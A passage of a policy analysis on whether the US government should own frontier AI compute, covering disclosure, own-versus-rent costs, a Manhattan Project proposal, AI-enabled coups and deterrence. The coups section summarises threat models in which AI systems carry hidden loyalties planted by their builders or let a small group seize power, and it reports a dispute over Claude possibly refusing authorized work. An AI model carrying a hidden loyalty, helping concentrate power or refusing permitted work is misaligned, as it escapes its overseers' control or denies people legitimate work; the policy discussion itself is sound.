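The government's practice supports this distinction. El Capitan does some of the most sensitive calculations in the country, yet NNSA published its location, maker, approximate price and measured speed while keeping the calculations secret. Similarly, Congress openly funded the NSA's data center in Utah as military construction, the Army Corps of Engineers announced the building contract, and officials held a groundbreaking ceremony, but the agency has never disclosed how much computing power the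 center has.

Going by those precedents, the agencies could publish the following about most of the projects without telling an adversary much:

- the sum that Congress provided and the sum obligated so far
- the vendor, the type of agreement and who owns the machine
- how the cost and the computing hours are divided between the agency and the company
- whether the machine has been delivered and is working
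- the unclassified rules on use, and the number of waivers granted
- the post responsible for the system, if naming the person would be dangerous

An agency could reasonably withhold floor plans, network connections, guard arrangements, the models installed and the chip counts at intelligence sites. It is harder to judge whether the intelligence agencies should withhold their total spending on chips, since one year's figure would partly reveal their computing capacity. They could publish it a few years late, once the chips were obsolete.

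The Defense Department can be quite open when it suits the department, as it was about Maven's workload and Grok's targets in the Mississippi case. If those numbers were safe to include in a public filing, it is hard to see how naming the person who runs Maven would do harm.

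## The arguments over whether the government should own frontier AI compute

The Defense Department can run a company's model on secret data without owning chips, by renting Amazon's classified cloud regions. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that are to supply AI for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The AI Arsenal would have added $29.5 billion worth of computers and buildings owned by the department. People in the field disagree about whether owning compute, meaning the chips and whatever keeps them running, would give the government anything it can't rent, and about whether owning enough of it would make the government too powerful.

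### What ownership is supposed to buy

The Pentagon has published very little argument for owning AI compute. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) justifies the AI Arsenal in three sentences. The Arsenal's two stated aims are to "maximize DoW and federal buying power" and to replace scattered GPU clusters with one organized portfolio. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop in a statement that "government-owned AI infrastructure" would build strategic advantage. Neither the budget document nor the statement explains why the department should buy compute rather than rent it.

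Buying power is a reasonable aim, since one large order usually gets a better price than twenty small ones. But only NVIDIA and AMD sell GPUs of this class in quantity, and a company that can sell nearly everything it makes has little reason to give discounts. Comparing the price per GPU that the government paid with what large cloud companies pay would show whether it got a better deal, but nobody can do that yet because the budget papers leave the quantity and unit cost blank.

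The security argument for government ownership comes mostly from commentators. Defence Blog takes "sovereign" to mean keeping military data off commercial platforms, which might face foreign legal demands or depend on suppliers that the Pentagon can't fully audit. That worry is fair for an ordinary commercial cloud but less convincing for Amazon's classified regions, where cleared staff already handle Secret and Top Secret data. Contractors also run the government's own machines at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, so ownership wouldn't remove private employees from the server room. The argument would be strong if government assessors regularly found fewer serious flaws at government-owned sites than at rented ones, but any such assessments are classified.

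Independence from vendors is a better argument, although the Anthropic dispute supports it less than it first seems to. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, report that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems months after the department blacklisted Anthropic. Government-owned GPUs would not have helped much, because staff had built Claude into their software and had to find and test a replacement. An agency can make models easier to replace while still renting its machines. US Cyber Command, for example, is building systems that let it swap one model for another from any maker, even an open-source Chinese one, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

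Owning its compute protects the government if a cloud company withdraws service. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after press reports that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. There is no public record of a cloud company doing this to an American agency, but one such cutoff would strengthen the case for ownership more than general arguments about sovereignty do.

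The last argument is that private customers will outbid the government or move faster than it. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Lehane (2026), made this argument in a letter to congressional leaders in May 2026. He wrote that models improve within months while new computing capacity takes much longer to install, so the government must secure now what it will need later. He compared this "strategic compute" to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the crude oil that the government stores in case supply is disrupted. He said that the compute must be "refreshable" and that a one-time funding request would not be enough.

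OpenAI would benefit, since agencies would run its models on the new machines, but the chip shortage is real. Cybersecurity Italia's *Intelligence Usa, 9 miliardi di dollari a NSA e CIA*, relaying The New York Times, describes an industry struggling to meet demand for high-end chips. But private buyers did not cause the agencies' lack of suitable buildings. The oil comparison is also flawed in an important way, because a chip loses much of its value in a few years, while oil stored in the 1980s still burns. Showing that private buyers crowd out agencies would require cases in which an agency had the money, the building and the power but could not get chips because commercial customers were ahead of it.

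### The proposal for a Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a 12-member body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as systems that are as good as or better than humans in all cognitive domains, but also wrote that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a far higher standard. All 12 members voted for the report.

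The commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, along with the money to pay them. It also proposed that the defense secretary give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority ratings for defense orders. A supplier must fill a DX order before any other.

Neither step requires the government to own GPUs. In the wartime Manhattan Project, the government owned the plants and companies such as DuPont ran them, but commissioner Michael Kuiken described something closer to a very large purchase. "It has to be contract vehicles with AI companies," he said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), adding that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The DX rating is an alternative to ownership for anyone worried about crowding out, because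 it lets the government have its orders filled first when it needs to. The rating can't supply a finished classified building, which the intelligence agencies also lacked.

The commission's evidence of a race drew criticism at once. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called it "threadbare". The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report as saying that the two countries are "neck and neck", with the lead depending on the technology. That covers many technologies and doesn't show that China has a state programme to build AGI. Good evidence would be Chinese budgets, sites or orders for a single large project of that kind. By early December 2026 Congress had not created the proposed American project.

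The Pentagon has since adopted the language of a race without arguing for it. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, quotes a January 2026 strategy memorandum that begins a sentence on system design with "In the AI arms race". She objects that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is ahead, so the figures come from firms that profit from the contest. She is right about the companies' interest, but outsiders can compare released models on the same tests, though not unreleased or classified models, which would matter most in a military race.

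### Chips that age and staff who leave

The sentence Singh quotes goes on to call for replacing components "at commercial velocity". But the budget line that contains the AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion has $1.18 billion planned for 2028 through 2031 combined, and that has to cover everything else in the line too. Under the published plan, the department would buy one generation of GPUs and keep it, though it might pay for new chips from another part of its budget or request more money later.

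If most new models keep running on chips that are four or five years old, critics are overstating the problem of obsolescence. At the intelligence agencies, old chips ran Mythos but not the newest versions of ChatGPT. Old GPUs could also do less demanding work, such as translating intercepts, while newer ones run the best models.

The second objection is that the government would struggle to hire and keep the engineers it needs. Federal salaries on the main pay scale top out just under $200,000 a year, and AI companies pay experienced engineers several times that. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has promised changes to hiring rules and heavy use of President Trump's "Tech Force", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Tech Force recruits technologists for terms of about two years, so many would leave before the machines they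 installed wore out.

However, staff at Livermore, a government laboratory, run El Capitan, which was the fastest computer in the world when it opened. They work for the laboratory's managing contractor, which isn't bound by the federal pay scale, and the AI Arsenal could use the same arrangement. But running a cluster is easier than training a frontier model, which no US agency is publicly known to have done. The objection would be much weaker if a laboratory trained a model close to the commercial frontier with its own staff, and it would be confirmed if a new cluster sat idle for lack of engineers.

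### Renting or owning 10,000 GPUs

Neither the Pentagon nor its critics have published a cost comparison, but a rough one is possible for 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, the number announced for Equinox, kept for four years. The assumptions below are round figures based on commercial prices for unclassified computing, and they leave out interest and resale value.

| Cost of owning | Assumption | Four-year cost |
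|---|---|---|
| Servers, network and storage | 139 racks at $4 million each | $556 million |
| Building | 18 megawatts at $12 million each, charged for 4 years of a 20-year life | $43 million |
| Electricity | 23.5 megawatts including cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $66 million |
| Staff, repairs and software | 5 percent of the hardware price each year | $111 million |
| Total | | $776 million |

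In 2025, cloud companies advertised these GPUs for about $4 to more than $10 an hour. At $5, the result depends on how much of the time the agency would use them.

| Share of hours in use | Owning | Renting by the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | $776 million | $1,577 million |
| 60 percent | $776 million | $1,051 million |
| 40 percent | $776 million | $701 million |
| 20 percent | $776 million | $350 million |

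Owning becomes cheaper than renting at about 44 percent use. Doubling the price of electricity raises that threshold only to 48 percent, and hardware that costs a quarter more raises it to 54 percent. A hardened building at twice the price, with the whole cost charged to the first four years, raises it to about two-thirds. A rental price of $10 lowers it to 22 percent. But an agency's actual use could plausibly be anywhere between 10 and 90 percent, a wider range than any of these changes produces. The operators of Lux plan to offer about four-fifths of its hours, and at that rate owning is clearly cheaper.

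A reserve of the kind Lehane wants would stand partly idle in quiet times. By this arithmetic, renting would be cheaper if the rented chips were available in a crisis, but the reserve's supporters doubt they would be. The extra cost of owning this cluster rather than renting at 20 percent use, about $425 million over four years, is in effect the price of insurance against that risk.

The calculation changes if the agency signs a long lease. Suppose a customer who reserves all 10,000 GPUs gets them for $3 an hour each, used or not. Renting then no longer saves money on idle hours, and four years cost about $1.05 billion. Owning is cheaper if the chips stay useful for more than about two years and eight months. Renting would be cheaper if they became obsolete sooner and the lease let the agency return them. Agencies mostly sign for one year at a time with options to renew, which makes the lower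 price hard to get. The commission's proposal for multiyear contracts would help.

Public prices are a poor guide to the cost of classified computing, and they probably make renting look cheaper than it is. A commercial cloud can sell one customer's idle hours to another, but a classified region has only a handful of customers, so Amazon has to recover the cost of idle chips from the same few agencies. Knowing what agencies pay per GPU-hour in classified regions and how busy their existing GPUs are would largely settle the question of cost. The government has both figures and could give them to Congress.

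### Secret compute and the people a ruler needs

A cheap and secure government cluster could still be a bad idea if it made abuse of power easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, gives the fullest version of this argument. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers, police, technicians and officials to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. In August 1991, Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems could do those people's jobs, a coup leader would need far fewer of them.

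Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. A head of state or an agency head could replace staff with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone who helped build a system could give it a hidden loyalty that would remain after other institutions adopted it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than any other at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

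A classified government cluster is most relevant to the last of these. Secrecy and need-to-know rules limit who knows what the models can do, and the developer can't see the prompts on a sealed machine. A small group could therefore use a very capable model for months without anyone outside it having a chance to object. Davidson and Hadshar's earlier paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), compared a single project with several. They thought a merger might make security and racing better or worse, but would make extreme concentration of power more likely.

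Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). People who want a national race to superintelligence usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If they are right, whoever controls the winning project would also have a decisive advantage over domestic opponents, including Congress and the courts, so supporters of a race can't easily dismiss that danger.

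Most of the safeguards Davidson and colleagues propose are ordinary checks applied to AI. They say models should refuse to help anyone seize power, and independent auditors should check models for hidden loyalties. The military should buy AI from several developers, and no one person should direct enough of it to carry out a coup. Agencies should log important uses and share powerful capabilities with more than one branch of government.

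The eight agreements for classified networks meet the demand for several suppliers, at least on paper. It is less clear that vendors can safely build models that refuse illegal orders. The D.C. Circuit let the department label Anthropic a risk because Claude might refuse authorized work, and an official who ordered something illegal would presumably call it authorized. Courts could distinguish the two cases, but a vendor could not be sure that they would.

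Others reply that private control has the same defect. Davidson and colleagues agree, and include the heads of AI companies among the people who might seize power. A company has no voters, no inspector general and no duty to answer records requests, and some founders can outvote all their other shareholders. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026), an advocacy report, describes federal support for data centers as "a corporate takeover of state capacity" that is already under way.

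Some reformers want public ownership for this reason. Lockwood, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, summarises a position paper from Vanderbilt University that calls for publicly owned and operated computing, data and models, and for utility-style regulation of private AI companies. In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), he asks what would stop AI development from moving to countries without such rules, since several have the space, power and money. This objection applies to the regulation but hardly to public ownership, because the government would control where its own GPUs are located.

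The reply about private control is correct, but it supports having several owners who can check one another, not government ownership as such. Renting classified computing gives the executive branch much the same secrecy as owning a machine, since a cloud operator would not normally look at what its customers do. A contract limit could help a little. The White House wanted the NSA's reported contract with Anthropic, which bans using the model on Americans' data, to be a template for other AI companies, according to Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*. The AI Arsenal would also have left private companies with far more computing than the government, so on its own it would not have given officials exclusive access to anything.

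A simpler objection is that none of this is possible yet. Current models make mistakes, and people still fly the aircraft, guard the buildings and sign the orders. The warning is about systems that don't exist, so how serious it is depends on how soon they arrive. The worry would be justified if the number of people needed to plan a strike or run a surveillance programme fell from hundreds to a handful while the logs stayed closed to Congress. Whoever owns the chips, the worry would be much weaker if agencies kept several people in each chain of approval and gave outside auditors the records.

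### What rival states might do

A large state project could also provoke other governments. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think a state would try to stop a rival that was close to superintelligence, for fear that the rival would dominate it or lose control of the AI. The state might start with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and finally attack the data centers or their power plants. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

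They therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They say its supporters assume that China would accept permanent inferiority, when it could act before the project finished. The original project stayed largely secret from Germany and Japan, but a modern one would need so much power and cooling that satellites would find it. The three favor wide military use of AI and stronger security for models, so they object to a bid for dominance rather than to a government cluster as such.

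A foreign government might not be able to tell whether a US data center runs logistics software or trains a superintelligent model, because the two look alike from above. The AI Arsenal was to have "strategic" computing, hardened walls and secret rooms, and the budget papers contain no limit on what the department would train there. Using several sites would make sabotage harder, but it would also make it harder for China to confirm that nothing alarming was going on. Washington could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by stating what the clusters are for, though a rival would want some way to check.

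States have attacked each other's weapons programmes before. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then put more money into a secret weapons programme, so the attack may have made the problem worse. AI training is probably harder to stop for long, because developers save copies of a model as they go and can resume on other machines. Refusing to build government clusters would not remove the fear, because commercial clusters raise it too and the largest clusters are private.

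The deterrence theory would gain support if a government publicly set a limit on AI development that it would enforce, or if investigators traced a sabotaged training run to a state. It would lose support if a very large government project went ahead in plain view and rivals responded only by building their own. Katzke and Futerman consider such an arms race self-defeating. They think the two countries could do better by agreeing on limits, which would work only if each could verify what the other was running.
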